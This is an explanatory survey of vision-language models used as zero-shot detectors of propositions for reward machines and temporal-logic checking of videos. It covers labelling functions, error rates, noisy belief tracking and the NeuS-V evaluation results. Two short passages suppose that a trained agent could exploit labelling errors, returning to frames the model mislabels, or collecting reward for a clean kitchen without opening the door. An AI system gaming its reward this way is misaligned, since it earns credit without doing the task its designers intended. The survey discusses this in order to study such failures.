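# Vision-language models as zero-shot detectors of task events for logical specifications

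## Propositions, labelling functions and the question put to the model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish). Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, and for many tasks that rule cannot depend only on the present moment. For example, if a robot should collect a red box and then a green one, the floor is empty afterwards whichever box it took first, so the final scene does not show whether the order was correct.

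Researchers often write such tasks in a formal language built on simple statements about the environment, such as "the drawer is open". The language can express order and memory, but it can't determine whether the drawer is open. In most published work, hand-written code for one particular simulator does that. A newer approach is to ask a vision-language model (VLM), a pretrained model that takes images and text and returns a similarity score or text.

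### One task as a formula and as an automaton

Take a robot that has to unlock a drawer, open it and put a cube inside. The scene exists as OGBench-Scene, a simulated manipulation environment in which Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, tested a VLM in this role. Three atomic propositions are enough for the task: *unlocked*, *open* and *inside*. An atomic proposition is a statement about the environment that is true or false at each time step. At any step some subset of the three holds, which makes 2³ = 8 possible subsets, and the usual notation for the collection of all subsets of a proposition set P is 2^P. The sequence of subsets over an episode is the trace. A short successful episode might have the trace

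∅, {unlocked}, {unlocked, open}, {unlocked, open}, {unlocked, open, inside}.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with operators that refer to time. In LTL the drawer task is

F (unlocked ∧ F (open ∧ F inside)),

where F means "eventually" (at this step or a later one) and ∧ means "and". At some step the drawer is unlocked, at that step or later it is open, and at that step or later the cube is inside. Other operators express other demands. With G for "always" and ¬ for "not", G ¬box forbids picking up a box at any step. With U for "until", the formula ¬open U unlocked keeps the drawer shut until the lock is off.

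Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and its standard interpretation uses infinite sequences. Agents' episodes are finite, so work on agents often uses the variant for finite traces, in which "always" means "up to the last step". *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) showed that this variant is less expressive than it appears, and proposed a more expressive logic that requires almost no extra computation.

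A reward machine turns the same task into a procedure. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite automaton with a set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states F (unrelated to the operator F above), and two functions. The transition function δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next state from the current state and the set of propositions that hold. In the simpler of the two forms they describe, the reward function δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ gives a number from the same two inputs. For the drawer, four states suffice:

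| Current state | Condition on the propositions | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing achieved | unlocked | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: drawer unlocked | open | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂: drawer opened | inside | u₃ (terminal) | 1 |

If the condition does not hold, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. On the trace above, it moves to u₁ at the second step and to u₂ at the third, stays there through the fourth, and gives a reward of 1 at the fifth. The machine matches the formula closely but not exactly, because a single step at which all three propositions hold satisfies the formula, while the machine moves along one edge per step and would need three steps. A more careful version would also have backward edges, for when someone shuts the drawer again before the cube is in. Parac and Ardon ask for such edges when they have a language model write the machine.

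*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees (2026)* describes LTL as declarative, because a formula specifies what should happen, and the reward machine as procedural, because it defines how to reward the agent. It adds that reward machines are only as expressive as regular expressions, so they cannot capture objectives over infinite sequences. They also cannot keep an open-ended count, such as how many times the robot has visited a place. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), formulas from the regular fragments of LTL, including the finite-trace variant, can be converted into reward machines that give a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 elsewhere. An error in the propositions therefore matters in much the same way whichever notation the designer starts with.

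The machine is useful in practice because its state works as memory. The reward for dropping the cube depends on history when the agent sees only the environment's current state, but not when it also sees the machine's. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairing the two states gives an ordinary decision process, to which standard learning algorithms apply. This assumes that the machine is in the right state, which depends entirely on the propositions fed into it.

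### The labelling function and why it is a bottleneck

The labelling function supplies those propositions by mapping an observation or state of the environment to the set of atomic propositions that hold in it. Definitions differ in the input they use. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a whole transition, L : S × A × S → 2^P, which consists of the state before an action, the action and the state after it. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, use a single state. For a VLM, the input is one or more images. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adds the requirement, for every variant, that the trace preserve enough history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. A labelling function that outputs only "an object was picked up" fails this requirement for the task with the red and green boxes, however accurate it is.

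A labelling function can be trivial to write in a simulator, where the program already stores how far the drawer has slid and one line of code can compare that distance with a limit. Neither a camera image nor a real kitchen provides this number directly. Li and colleagues observe that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on labelling functions that people designed by hand on top of the simulator. So although the task language works anywhere, someone has to rebuild the labelling function for each environment.

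One alternative is to train a classifier on labelled trajectories, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* does. This removes the hand-written code but requires labelled data. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such classifiers on 2,000 episodes per environment, which came to 3.7 million labelled steps in their robotics environment. They could read the labels from the simulator, but on a real robot a person would have to supply them, and supply more for each new proposition.

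Neither route guarantees correct answers outside a simulator. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede in their conclusion that perfect event detectors are unrealistic in many real problems, and that it is unclear what state a reward machine should move to when a detector is known to fail some of the time. Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, which has to judge from noisy or obstructed sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is. They keep a probability distribution over the machine's states instead of assuming one state, and in one experiment they use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to supply the labels. A pretrained model may save the labour of writing code or collecting labels for every proposition, but it does not remove the noise.

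### Forms of the question

Pretrained models differ in what they return, and the same proposition can reach them in several forms.

The oldest form in this literature is image-text similarity. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, consists of two encoders that map an image and a text into the same vector space. For an image vector v and a text vector t, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

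similarity = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖).

The similarity score is high when the caption fits the picture. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this score directly as a graded reward for the agent. A labelling function has to return true or false, so it needs a threshold θ. For example, it could report *open* whenever the similarity with "an open drawer" exceeds θ. The score does not determine θ, and a value that works for one caption may not work for another.

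An open-vocabulary object detector takes an object's name in free text and returns boxes around matching regions of the image, normally with a confidence for each. It suits propositions about presence, such as "a pedestrian is in view", better than propositions about an object's state. A drawer is in the picture whether it is open or shut, so the designer must either search for "open drawer" or write a rule about where the boxes lie. Parac and Ardon point to a 2024 system by Yunhao Yang, Cyrus Neary and Ufuk Topcu in which a language model constructs the automaton and a detector of this type evaluates its propositions. The system uses the automaton directly as a controller and learns no policy.

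A VLM that generates text can take an ordinary question: "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no." Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Instead of keeping only the word, a program can read off the probabilities of the two answers and use

confidence = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

Token probabilities give a graded score that a designer can cut at a threshold or pass to a probabilistic tracker, but not every commercial interface offers them. However, a model may be right on far fewer than 90% of the frames it scores at 0.9. Calibration adjusts scores or thresholds to match how often the model is right.

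All of these forms can work on one frame at a time, but a query can also cover a batch of frames. In the drawer scene, Parac and Ardon send the VLM a description of the scene, a question about one proposition, and a numbered series of frames in time order. The model writes a brief analysis of the visual evidence and then a 0 or 1 for every frame. Batching reduces the number of calls, and neighbouring frames can help when one frame is ambiguous, such as when the gripper hides the handle. However, the frames must be collected before the query is sent, so batching a whole episode rules out step-by-step control. The model also no longer judges each frame separately, and Parac and Ardon cite earlier evidence that a VLM may score an observation higher merely because it comes later in the sequence.

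The last form of question is about when an event happened. For a simulated room in which the agent picks up coloured boxes and balls, the same researchers ask "At which frame does the red box disappear from the environment?" and request a frame number, or −1 if it never does. This one query replaces hundreds of yes/no judgements. It works because each box can disappear at most once; a recurring event would need a list of frames as the answer.

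### Lasting states and momentary events

Parac and Ardon resort to a frame number because of the kind of proposition involved. They separate lasting propositions, which hold until something changes them, from momentary ones, which hold only at the step where the event happens. For example, *open* is lasting, because once the drawer is out, every later frame shows it until someone pushes it back, while "a box was just picked up" is momentary.

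A still image is often enough for the first kind and often useless for the second. If the red box is missing from a frame, the agent may have picked it up one step ago or a minute ago, or the box may be behind the camera. The definition over transitions needs its extra arguments here, because a pickup is a fact about two successive states. The two distinctions do not coincide, though. In a grid world that Parac and Ardon also use, "the agent stands on a red object" is momentary by their definition, because it stops holding as soon as the agent moves on, yet a single image shows it.

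Missed detections also differ in their consequences. If the model misses the open drawer in one frame, it can still detect it in the next, and the reward machine advances one step late. If it misses the pickup, no later frame repeats the event, and the machine stays in its current state even though the pickup has happened. Later frames help less when the model's mistakes are systematic, because a drawer that looks shut from one camera angle will keep looking shut from that angle.

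### Measuring the errors

Three quantities describe how well a model labels a proposition. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true instances that the model reports. The false positive rate is the share of steps reported as true among those where the proposition is false. Precision is the share of reported instances that are true. Computing any of them requires ground truth. Simulator experiments use oracle labels, which are proposition values read from the simulator.

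Recall and the false positive rate describe the model's behaviour on true and false steps separately. Precision depends in addition on the base rate, the share of steps on which the proposition is true. Real reports make up a share recall × base rate of all steps, and false reports make up a share false positive rate × (1 − base rate), so

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

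Suppose a model has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and the proposition is true on 1% of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the model correctly reports 95 of the 100 true instances and falsely reports the event on 198 of the other 9,900 steps. Its precision is 95 / (95 + 198), or about 0.32, so about two out of three reported events never happened. If the proposition were true half the time, the same model would have a precision of about 0.98. Reaching a precision of 0.9 on the rare event with the same recall would require a false positive rate of roughly 0.001.

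Plain accuracy does not measure this problem. The model in the example is right on 98% of steps, but a program that always answered "false" would be right on 99%. Parac and Ardon's grid world is a milder case. The agent stands on a circle in 4.3% of frames, and the VLM detected this with 99.4% accuracy and 98.7% recall, but 88.5% precision. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%, which is enough to make one in nine positive reports false because the proposition is rarely true.

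Many propositions in these tasks are rarely true, because the events that advance a reward machine are usually brief. The machine can also make the effect of a single error last. In state u₂ of the drawer example, one false report of *inside* ends the episode and gives the full reward. With a false positive rate of 0.02 and independent errors, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Real errors are not independent, as Li and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper, so the true figure could be well below that in one environment, while in another the agent may find a camera view that the model mislabels every time.

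### What "zero-shot" excludes

A model labels zero-shot when it has not been trained on labelled data from the environment at hand. Rocamonde and colleagues call this "learning-free". The term excludes the trained classifiers described above and any VLM fine-tuned on annotated frames of the drawer. It does not restrict pretraining, so the model may already have seen many drawers. It also allows distillation, in which a small, fast classifier learns from the large model's labels, because this uses no human labels.

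Several common aids fall between these cases. A threshold θ chosen by trying values on labelled frames is in effect a classifier with one trained parameter. Example images are another aid. In the grid world and the drawer scene, Parac and Ardon attach two reference frames to each question, one in which the proposition holds and one in which it does not, so the five propositions in each environment require ten labelled examples. They also estimate the VLM's true and false positive rates by comparing its answers with the ground truth on a set of trajectories. These estimates don't change the answers, but they determine how much weight later stages give each answer. Written hints also aid the model and need no labels. The question about the drawer's lock states that a red handle means a locked drawer, and the scene description adds that a cube that isn't visible is inside the drawer.

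These aids take far less work than labelling millions of steps, and "zero-shot" is a reasonable shorthand for "without fine-tuning". But they make adding a proposition more work. A bare question only requires writing one sentence, whereas reference frames require someone to find and check two images. A fitted threshold or an estimated error rate requires a labelled sample large enough to contain the event, so the sample can't be small if the event happens on only 1% of steps.

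## GPT-4o reading a traffic light for a reward machine

In their 2024 study of noisy labels, Li and colleagues ran an early test of a pretrained model as a zero-shot labelling function. They showed GPT-4o pictures of a small driving game, asked one question about each picture, and used the answers to track a reward machine. They compared GPT-4o with a classifier trained on about 103,000 labelled steps of the same game. The test is a small part of the study, which is mostly about how a reward machine should change state when the labels from any labeller, pretrained or not, may be wrong.

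### The driving task and its reward machine

In the Traffic Light game, the agent drives along a road on a grid, collects a package and brings it home. It crosses an intersection on the way there and again on the way back. At each step it can drive forwards, drive backwards, wait or make a U-turn. The light at the intersection stays green for a random time, turns yellow for one step, stays red for a random time and then turns green again.

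The agent's camera faces forwards, so the agent sees the colour of the light when it drives forwards into the intersection but not when it reverses into it. This makes the environment partially observable, meaning that the observations leave out something that affects the task.

The task needs three propositions: the agent is at the package, the agent is at home, and the agent is in the intersection while the light is red. The reward machine has to track whether the agent has collected the package and whether it has ever crossed on red, which makes four combinations. Reaching the package gives a reward of 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, the workshop version of the study, that returning home with the package ends the episode and gives another 1, or −1 if the agent ever crossed on red. They compare the penalty to a traffic ticket that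 arrives by post, since the reward doesn't reveal the violation until the agent gets home.

### One question about each picture

GPT-4o received an image of the whole grid, with a red triangle marking the agent. The prompt contained a statement that the triangle was inside one of the cells, followed by "What is the color of the cell? Answer in a single word."

The prompt asks about colour and doesn't mention traffic lights or crossings, so a rule outside the model has to turn the word "red" into the proposition that the agent is in the intersection during a red light. The designer had therefore already done the harder part by reducing a statement about traffic to a question about colour. This works because a cell in a grid world has one flat colour, but a photograph of a real junction would need a different question.

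### Three ways to turn labels into a machine state

Li and colleagues compare three methods for inferring the reward machine's state from a model's output. Here h_t is the history of observations and actions up to step t, and M(h_t) is the model's output at that step.

Naive tracking treats the labels as correct. It takes the state it assumed at the previous step and applies the machine's transition function to the reported set of propositions:

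û_t = δᵤ(û_{t−1}, M(h_t)).

If the model returns probabilities, the 2022 version thresholds each one at 0.5. Naive tracking can't represent uncertainty, and one wrong label affects every later state it tracks.

Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a state belief, a probability for each state of the machine. The model now has to give a probability for each set of propositions σ, and the update is

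ũ_t[u] = Σ ũ_{t−1}[u′] · M(h_t)[σ], summed over all pairs (u′, σ) for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

IBU pairs each state the machine may have been in with each set of propositions that may hold now. For each pair, it multiplies the two probabilities and adds the product to the probability of the state that the pair leads to. Multiplying them is correct only if the current label is independent of the labels that produced the previous belief.

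The third method, which Li and colleagues call temporal dependency modelling, skips the propositions and predicts the state directly. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, on histories paired with the machine's true state. The network outputs the state belief.

To compare the methods in theory, they call a method consistent if some model exists with which it gives the correct probability of every machine state for every possible history. In a fully observable environment, all three methods are consistent because a perfect labeller exists and perfect labels give the right state. In a partially observable environment, only direct prediction is guaranteed to be consistent.

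Their counterexamples can be restated with a hidden coin that shows heads or tails for a whole episode, each with probability 0.5. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if the coin shows heads, and no edge leads back. If the agent never sees the coin, the correct belief is 0.5 for each state. Naive tracking can't represent this belief because it has to pick one state.

Suppose an agent using IBU sees nothing at the first step and tails at the second. After the first step, the correct belief is again 0.5 for u₁, and IBU can reach it. The second observation shows that the coin was tails all along, so the machine never left u₀ and the correct probability of u₁ is now zero. IBU can't move that 0.5 back to u₀ because the machine has no edge out of u₁, so no label at the second step can correct the belief, however good the model is. A history-based predictor could in principle learn the correct belief,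 because it is a function of the history.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a trained network will be accurate. Direct prediction is also not zero-shot, because it needs histories labelled with the true states of one particular machine, and a new task over the same propositions needs new training. A proposition labeller can be used with any machine that shares its vocabulary. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit of direct prediction and note that some transitions may occur too rarely in the data for a network to learn them. They also mention a compromise, a second classifier that combines an existing model's outputs and corrects for correlations between its errors, but training it would also require labelled data. For these reasons they tested GPT-4o only with naive tracking and IBU.

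### How GPT-4o scored

The test used 100 episodes in which the agent acted at random. Li and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the probability that the belief assigned to the machine's true state at each step, then averaged the result over all steps. Full confidence in the right state scores 0. Naive tracking assigns the true state zero probability whenever it is wrong, which would score minus infinity, so they set a floor at ln 0.01, or about −4.6. An average of −1.0 for naive tracking therefore means that it had the wrong state on about 22% of steps. A belief spread evenly over four states would score −1.39.

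With both methods, GPT-4o's labels scored nearly as well as the trained classifier's and far better than those from a network with random weights. So for this question, a pretrained model could replace 2,000 labelled episodes with almost no loss. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is an effective zero-shot model here.

That conclusion rests on one environment and one question about colour. A network with random weights is also a weak baseline. The trained classifier is a more informative comparison, but neither labeller can see the light when the agent reverses through the intersection. The score therefore partly reflects missing information that a better vision model could not supply.

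IBU also needs probabilities, which a one-word answer does not contain. Li and colleagues do not report whether they read GPT-4o's token probabilities or treated each word as certain. If they treated each word as certain, IBU and naive tracking would produce the same belief.

The larger gap is that they trained no agent on GPT-4o's labels. A random agent encounters the model's mistakes only by chance, whereas a trained agent may learn to return to situations in which a mistake earns it reward. A poor score on random episodes also doesn't mean that training will fail. In Colour Matching, the study's robotics environment, only direct prediction tracked the machine accurately on random episodes, yet agents with all three methods learned the task. The uncertain cases there arise when the robot is near the distance at which a pillar counts as reached, and a trained agent can drive closer.

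### How errors add up

The drawer example gave the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps. For k queries with independent errors and a false positive rate of q, that chance is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With naive tracking and an edge that depends on this proposition alone, the formula gives the probability that the reward machine has moved when it should not have.

Independent noise can also distort a belief. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* tracks a belief over simulated sensors. In one experiment, the agent had to fetch coffee and take it to an office while all three relevant sensors were noisy, and a little probability moved to the accepting state at every step. The program ended an episode once terminal states held half of the belief, so long episodes could stop before the agent had done anything useful. The agent with the correct, hand-written machine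 did worse than an agent with a machine learned from noisy data, because probability built up more slowly in the learned machine.

The same formula appears in IBU for a different reason. Let b_k be the probability that IBU assigns to "the event has happened" after k queries, each with a reported probability of q. The new belief consists of the old one plus a share q of what remained:

b_k = b_{k−1} + q(1 − b_{k−1}).

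Therefore 1 − b_k = (1 − q)(1 − b_{k−1}), so b_k = 1 − (1 − q)^k when b₀ = 0. The belief can grow with k even if the model makes no new error. If all k queries concern the same fact, the later ones add no information, and the belief should stay at q.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it has a fixed probability of gold for each cell. On the grid that Li and colleagues printed on their conference poster, the four cells with real gold have a probability of 0.8, and two cells with pyrite have 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at the last of these:

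| Digs at the same cell | Belief under IBU | Warranted belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Either every dig at that cell yields gold or none does, so only the first dig should change the belief. After five digs, IBU is more confident about this worthless cell than it would be after one dig at a cell with real gold. The calculation would be correct for digs at different cells if their contents were independent. For example, digging once at each of two cells that each have a 0.8 probability of gold justifies a belief of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 that gold has been obtained.

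### What the trained agents did

Li and colleagues trained agents in this mining task and in two environments with neural-network labellers, Traffic Light and a household task called Kitchen. Those labellers learned from ground-truth labels and kept learning from the agent's own episodes during training, so a shortage of data does not explain what follows.

In the mining task, naive tracking counted any probability above 0.5 as gold, so its agent usually dug at the nearby pyrite cell, whose estimated probability of gold was 0.6, and then went straight to the depot. The agent with IBU dug several times in the same place, as expected from the table. The third method was a version of IBU that updates only at the first dig in each cell, and its agent dug at several different cells before leaving.

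In Traffic Light, the agent with naive tracking learned to reverse through the intersection without waiting, even on red. Li and colleagues estimate that the light is red 36% of the time in the long run. Because this is below 50%, naive tracking records no violation at a blind crossing. With the 2022 version's reward of −1, one blind crossing lowers the expected reward for getting home from 1 to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, but the tracked state does not reflect this risk. After two blind crossings far apart in time, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.64², or about 0.59, and naive tracking still records none.

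IBU works well here because the light at one crossing is a poor predictor of the light at a much later one. The IBU agent and the agent with direct state prediction both learned to face the intersection and wait for green.

The outcome is the opposite in Kitchen. A cleaning robot starts outside a kitchen where up to three chores need doing: the dishes, the stove and the rubbish. Each is already done with probability 1/3, and the robot can't see which until it goes in. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving the house once everything is clean, and loses 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and 0.05 for each chore.

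While the robot is outside, the best available estimate of the probability that the dishes are clean stays at 1/3, because the dishes don't change while it waits. Under IBU, the belief rises to 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps, which is about 0.98 after ten. By then, the belief that all three chores are done is about 0.95, when the correct value is (1/3)³, or about 0.04. The agent with IBU wandered around outside and often never went in. The agent with naive tracking also had an inaccurate belief, but it did the job properly. Since 1/3 is below 0.5, it treated every chore as undone and went to look.

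These agents received correct rewards throughout training. The noisy labels affected only the machine state that the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) received as an input. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of labelling model does not change which behaviour is optimal, and a policy that also sees the whole history could in theory learn to ignore a bad state estimate. In practice, the agents did not learn to do this. Agents that relied on memory alone, without the reward machine, made little progress in any of the environments.

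A zero-shot pipeline usually has a bigger problem, because it also uses the model's labels to compute the reward. The kitchen agent in the experiment earned nothing by staying outside, but if its reward had come from the belief, it could have collected most of the reward for a clean kitchen without opening the door.

### Why a pretrained model repeats its mistakes

GPT-4o's errors in the driving game are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame, and the same holds for other pretrained models that label video. The model's weights and the prompt wording stay the same between queries, and successive frames of a slow scene are almost identical, so the answers should be almost identical too, apart from sampling randomness.

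The causes of error also tend to last. Li and colleagues list slush on a car's camera lens, sun glare and a truck that hides the traffic light, each of which spoils many frames in a row.

This limits how much it helps to question the model repeatedly. If a model is wrong on 10% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it gives the same answer on all five frames, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. An IBU belief is worse than the vote because it treats each repeated answer as new evidence.

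The remedy from the mining task was to update only once for each distinct place, which requires a list of places. Li and colleagues point out that it does not extend to environments with infinitely many states, where any number of similar views may share an error. Later work has mostly kept the assumption that errors are independent. The noisy-sensor method described above assumes that each proposition's probability depends only on its own current sensor reading. The belief update in *RM-VLM* also assumes independent errors, but it adds prior knowledge of which propositions can hold in which machine state.

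The usual accuracy figures also don't show whether errors are correlated. The errors behind a 2% false positive rate could be random, or they could all come from one camera angle that makes up 2% of the data. A tester has to check how the errors cluster within episodes and camera views to tell the two cases apart.

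## Checking videos against temporal logic formulas, frame by frame

The reward machines described so far had to keep up with an agent as it acted. A finished video is easier to handle because a program can label every frame before checking the formula, and no agent acts on the labels in the meantime. A group at the University of Texas at Austin has worked on this since 2023. Its systems combine a language model that writes the formula, a vision model that labels the frames, and a model checker, a program that calculates whether, or with what probability, a system satisfies a formula.

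### A controller and a search engine

The detector-checked controller mentioned earlier comes from *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2023). The paper's algorithm gives a pretrained model a plain-text task description and turns the answer into an automaton of conditions and actions, which a model checker can verify before the controller runs. A vision-language model then matches camera images to the wording of the conditions. For example, a controller for crossing a road might move from "wait" to "cross" when "green light" holds, and the vision-language model would determine from the image whether it does. A wrong label leads directly to a wrong action because no learned policy comes between them.

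*Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification* (Yang, Gaglione and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to recorded video. The user describes an event or a rule in words, and the program returns the clips that satisfy it. GPT-4 extracts noun phrases as atomic propositions, then writes the rules as finite-trace LTL formulas. For example, "Never show faces" becomes G ¬faces.

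An open-vocabulary detector, Grounded-SAM, gives each proposition a confidence score in each frame. To convert scores into probabilities, Yang and colleagues ran the detector on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and fitted a curve to the share of correct detections at each score:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (score − 0.56))).

The curve is steep, so a score of 0.50 gives a probability of about 5% and a score of 0.60 gives about 88%. Scores of 0.64 or more count as certainly true, and scores of 0.38 or less count as certainly false.

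The program uses these probabilities to build what later papers call a video automaton. With n propositions, each frame gets 2ⁿ states, one for every combination of true and false, so six propositions over 300 frames would need 19,200 states. Every state of one frame connects to every state of the next, and the probability of entering a state is the product of the probabilities of its labels. The two cut-offs reduce the number of states because the program drops any state with zero probability.

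The model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that satisfy the formula. The search usually included a video only if this total was above 50%. It left out one college promotional video, which satisfied "never show faces" with a probability of 0.7%.

Yang and colleagues tested the search on two human-annotated datasets. On HMDB-51, a collection of short clips of human actions, they checked privacy rules and reached about 90% precision and over 80% recall. On nuScenes, a driving dataset that they cut into ten-frame clips, they reached about 95% precision and over 80% recall. Precision also depends on the base rate here, and two of the three driving rules had the form "if there is a bicycle, there is a human", which holds automatically in any clip without a bicycle.

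They describe the results as having probabilistic guarantees, but these guarantees depend on the stated assumption that the detector is as accurate on new video as on the validation photographs. ImageNet is also a lenient test. Every photograph contains an object from the list of labels, so the curve measures how often the detector identifies the right object but gives little evidence of how often it reports an object that is absent. The detector is also limited to static scenes, so for traffic rules that mention braking and accelerating, people labelled the car's actions by hand in every frame.

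### How NeuS-V scores a video

Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, replaced the detector with a VLM that answers questions, so propositions can describe actions. Their system, NeuS-V, evaluates text-to-video models by measuring whether the events in the prompt happen, and in the right order.

Language models (GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview) first turn the prompt into propositions and formulas. For example, "Snow falling until it covers the ground" becomes *snow falling* U *it covers the ground*. The models write four formulas per prompt, covering the objects present, their positions, their actions and the prompt as a whole.

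This step can fail before any frame is labelled if the formula misstates the prompt. Sharan and colleagues print a sample formula about positions for "A dog barking until someone throws a ball" that requires a clock on a mantelpiece, with a fireplace beneath it, in every frame. Their object formula for a prompt about a river that flows until storm clouds gather requires both the river and the clouds throughout. Even with perfect labels, a good video would score low on either formula.

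The VLM, an open model called InternVL2-8B, then receives three consecutive frames and one proposition. The prompt asks "Is there {proposition} present in the sequence of frames?" and allows only "Yes" or "No". The confidence is the probability of the tokens in the answer:

c = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t_k | t₁, …, t_{k−1}),

where each probability also depends on the proposition and the frames. A one-token answer leaves a single factor. Unlike the ratio of "yes" to "yes plus no" given earlier, this formula applies to whichever answer the model wrote. A confident "No" therefore has a high value too, and the program has to turn it into a low score for the proposition.

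Sharan and colleagues next calibrated the models' confidence scores. They took photographs and captions from the COCO Captions dataset and created false pairs by matching photographs with captions of other photographs, for a total of 40,000 true and false pairs. They asked four open models about every pair, namely Llama 3.2 Vision and the versions of InternVL2 with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, they tried every available confidence score as a threshold and kept the one with the highest accuracy. They plot the resulting curves but do not list the thresholds, so anyone reusing a model has to repeat the fit.

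The calibration uses labelled data, but none from the videos under test, so NeuS-V remains zero-shot in the sense used here. But the fit may not transfer well to those videos. A caption taken from a random other photograph is usually obviously wrong, whereas a video may show a near miss, such as a cyclist who almost turns. The threshold is also chosen to maximise accuracy, so it depends on the share of true pairs in the calibration set, and an event in a video may be far rarer than a true caption in that set.

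The calibrated scores determine the transition probabilities of the video automaton, which is formally a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. In one example with five propositions about a car and a cyclist, the VLM gives 0.8 to "cyclist turns" and 0.9 to "cyclist avoids obstacle". Two other propositions are certain to hold and one is certain not to. The state in which the cyclist turns and avoids the obstacle then has the probability

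1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.72.

Storm, an open-source model checker, calculates the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. NeuS-V converts this probability into a rank between 0 and 1 by comparing it with those of a large sample of generated videos. The final score is the average rank over the four formulas. A score of 0.7 therefore means roughly that the video did better than 70% of the sample, not that it has a 70% probability of matching the prompt.

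The chain treats the labels of different frames as independent, because the probability of entering a state is the same from every state of the previous frame. A reward machine for the same formula, run with independent belief updating, would give the same result, because both methods add up the probabilities of all accepted traces. Formal verification makes this sum exact, but it does not correct the independence assumption that caused the errors in the kitchen task.

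### What the threshold does to a formula

Suppose a proposition p never holds in a 30-frame clip, and the VLM gives it a confidence of 0.05 in each frame. If the program keeps these scores and treats the frames as independent, the compounding formula from the traffic-light experiment gives "eventually p" a probability of 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 0.79. If a threshold first sets the scores to 0, the probability is 0.

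The result also depends on how densely the program samples the video:

| Labelled frames | "Eventually p" with scores kept | "Eventually p" with scores cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0 |

Nothing in the video changes between the rows.

"Always" has the opposite problem. If p holds throughout and the VLM gives it 0.95 in each of 30 frames, "always p" has a probability of only 0.21. Raising scores above an upper cut-off to 1 would fix this. Yang and colleagues use both an upper and a lower cut-off in their video search, but they introduced them to keep the automaton small.

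Their cut-offs would not catch every case. A detector score of 0.50 for "faces" lies between the two cut-offs, and the fitted curve converts it to a probability of about 0.047. Thirty such frames give "eventually faces" a probability of about 0.77. The search would then reject the video for showing faces, even though each frame has an estimated 95% probability of containing none.

A high threshold can also remove real events. If a cyclist signals in only one frame and the VLM gives that frame 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 discards the event, and the video can no longer satisfy "eventually the cyclist signals". The best threshold therefore depends on the formula, the number of frames and how long the event lasts. Fitting a threshold for accuracy on single photographs leaves out all three factors.

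### Agreement with human ratings

To test NeuS-V, Sharan and colleagues generated 640 videos from 160 prompts with four text-to-video models. Twenty volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well each video matched its prompt, separately from its visual quality. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and NeuS-V's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The first two columns show results when the VLM saw one frame per question.

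| Video generator | Llama 3.2, one frame | InternVL2-8B, one frame | InternVL2-8B, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Pika | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| T2V-Turbo-v2 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| CogVideoX-5B | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

Using three frames helped with every generator, which fits the earlier distinction between lasting states and momentary events. The choice of labeller mattered at least as much. With Llama 3.2 as the labeller, the scores were almost unrelated to human judgement. Sharan and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence, which skewed its probabilities so heavily that calibration could not correct them. A threshold can only separate true from false propositions if the model gives them different scores.

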